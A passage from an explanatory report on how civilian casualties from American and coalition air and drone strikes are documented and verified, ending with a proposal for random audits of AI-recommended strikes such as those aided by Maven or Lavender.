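| Fair | Two or more credible sources report it, and a likely or confirmed strike took place nearby |
| Weak | Only one source reports it |
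| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible |
| Discounted | Evidence shows that the dead were fighters, that another party was responsible, or that no civilians came to harm |

These grades let readers ignore the weaker claims, but an incident with excellent evidence remains "fair" rather than "confirmed" until a military admits to it. Two sources may also be repeating the same rumour. The method misses deaths that nobody reports, such as those of two children in Qaiyara, aged five and eight, who were hiding under the stairs when a strike brought down the staircase. Their deaths were in no public database until Khan and Gopal visited in person.

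Remote recording can cover far more ground, though. In June 2026 Airwars released findings on 1,000 incidents across 14 countries in the Iran war.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked American covert strikes until 2020, used ranges instead of grades. Its *Our methodology* explains that if one source reported five dead civilians and others said all the dead were militants, staff entered "0–5", so the lower total left out every disputed civilian and the upper total included them all. This method shows the uncertainty but produces wide ranges. For 2009 to 2015 the Bureau counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths, while the official count was 64 to 116.

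The Bureau's lower figure is probably too low, because field researchers often found civilians among people whom early reports had vaguely called "tribesmen". But the Bureau had names for fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 dead it recorded, so it usually relied on someone else's description of them. It also acknowledges it missed many strikes in Afghanistan because no journalist reported them.

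### When the troops leave

American soldiers used to do some of these checks themselves. Between 2006 and 2010 they lived at outposts in the side valleys of the Pech, in eastern Afghanistan. Morgan's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet’s mettle—and shortcomings* describes how a patrol could hike to the scene of a strike, sometimes within hours, to photograph it and talk to the families.

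By the end of 2012 only one outpost remained, and a year later there were none. Operation Haymaker, the drone campaign whose dead the military labelled EKIA, took place in these mountains as the troops withdrew. Using drones kept soldiers out of danger but meant that nobody was nearby to check who had died. After a strike in the Watapur area in September 2013, the military acknowledged three civilian deaths. A cleric sent by the Afghan president to investigate concluded there had been more.

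Having troops in a country didn't guarantee that investigators would visit the site of a strike. *In Search of Answers*, a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, examined 228 American military investigations from 2002 to 2015, when the United States had large forces in Afghanistan and, for much of the period, Iraq. Investigators visited the site in only 16 percent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent, according to The Intercept (2020). After a March 2017 strike in Mosul, however, a military team inspected the site twice, and the coalition accepted that 105 civilians had died.

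### How often a finding changed anything

Airwars has measured its own influence on the coalition's count. It examined 91 incidents from 2016 and 2017 that the coalition had asked it about, and matched 70 to assessments that the military later declassified. Airwars reports in *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths went nowhere* (Responsible Statecraft, 2022) that the coalition accepted civilian harm in three of the 70 and took any further steps in only seven. In at least 18, staff had rejected the claim before Airwars replied, and there was no sign that they reopened the file.

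Most of these assessments went no further than a yes-or-no form, on which a single "no" was enough to reject the claim. In one case, Airwars supplied exact coordinates for a strike in one Mosul neighbourhood, but the coalition closed the file on the grounds that it had not bombed a different neighbourhood. The 70 cases may have been harder than average, since the coalition was asking for missing details. But by 2022 it had accepted 1,417 civilian deaths in the whole campaign, about a sixth of the 8,168 that Airwars considered likely.

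Corrections to the count rarely led to payments. The coalition had judged Razzo's claim credible within six weeks of the strike, but left his family out of its public total because of what it called an administrative oversight. It corrected the total after Khan and Gopal took up the case, and offered him $15,000. Razzo, who had put his losses at more than $500,000, refused. He was the first person in Iraq or Syria to get such an offer during the war against ISIS. Records of more than 1,300 assessments, described in The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), show fewer than a dozen condolence payments and no findings of wrongdoing. Across all its operations, the Pentagon made no payments to civilians in 2020 and one in 2021, according to The Nation (2024).

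Changes to procedure are harder to count. The inquiry into the Razzo strike concluded that the targeting process "remains sound". The Kabul strike did lead to the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan, but the DoW Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's objectives by the end of September 2025. The Bureau says government insiders attributed the 2016 release of official drone casualty figures to pressure from it and similar groups. In 2019, President Trump dropped the requirement to publish them.

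Military officials also admitted that they had not analysed their assessments together to look for patterns, according to Khan (2021) in *The Civilian Casualty Files*. A single inquiry can correct the record for one family, but someone has to compare the files to notice a mistake that recurs across them.

### What a random audit would need

An audit of AI-recommended strikes would have to start with a complete list of them, including those that nobody has complained about. Someone outside the chain of command should draw a random sample from that list. The military would also have to keep records of what the reviewer saw, the score and threshold at the time, and how long the review took, so that the audit could explain the mistakes as well as count them.

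The investigators would then follow the same steps as Khan and Gopal, relying on evidence that neither the software nor the reviewer had used. They should decide who the target was before they see his score, so that the score doesn't bias their judgment. Where they can't reach a site, they could interview relatives and employers by phone, though this would leave more cases unresolved.

Suppose auditors examine 400 strikes and establish that 280 targets were fighters and 60 were not, but can't tell in the other 60 cases. The error rate is then between 15 and 30 percent. The auditors should publish both figures, because an army that counted the unresolved targets as fighters would report only 15 percent. They should also report bystander deaths separately, since a strike that kills a fighter can also kill his neighbours.

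Two reporters surveyed 103 strikes as part of an 18-month investigation. The coalition first told them it lacked the time and staff to check more than a handful of coordinates, but a team of Air Force analysts eventually checked all 103.

Neither the American nor the Israeli military appears to have published an audit like this. The reported Israeli check covered several hundred names recommended by Lavender, not people killed in strikes. Outsiders can't draw a sample of the American strikes that Maven's algorithms have aided because, as Shabibi notes, the number of those strikes is still classified.
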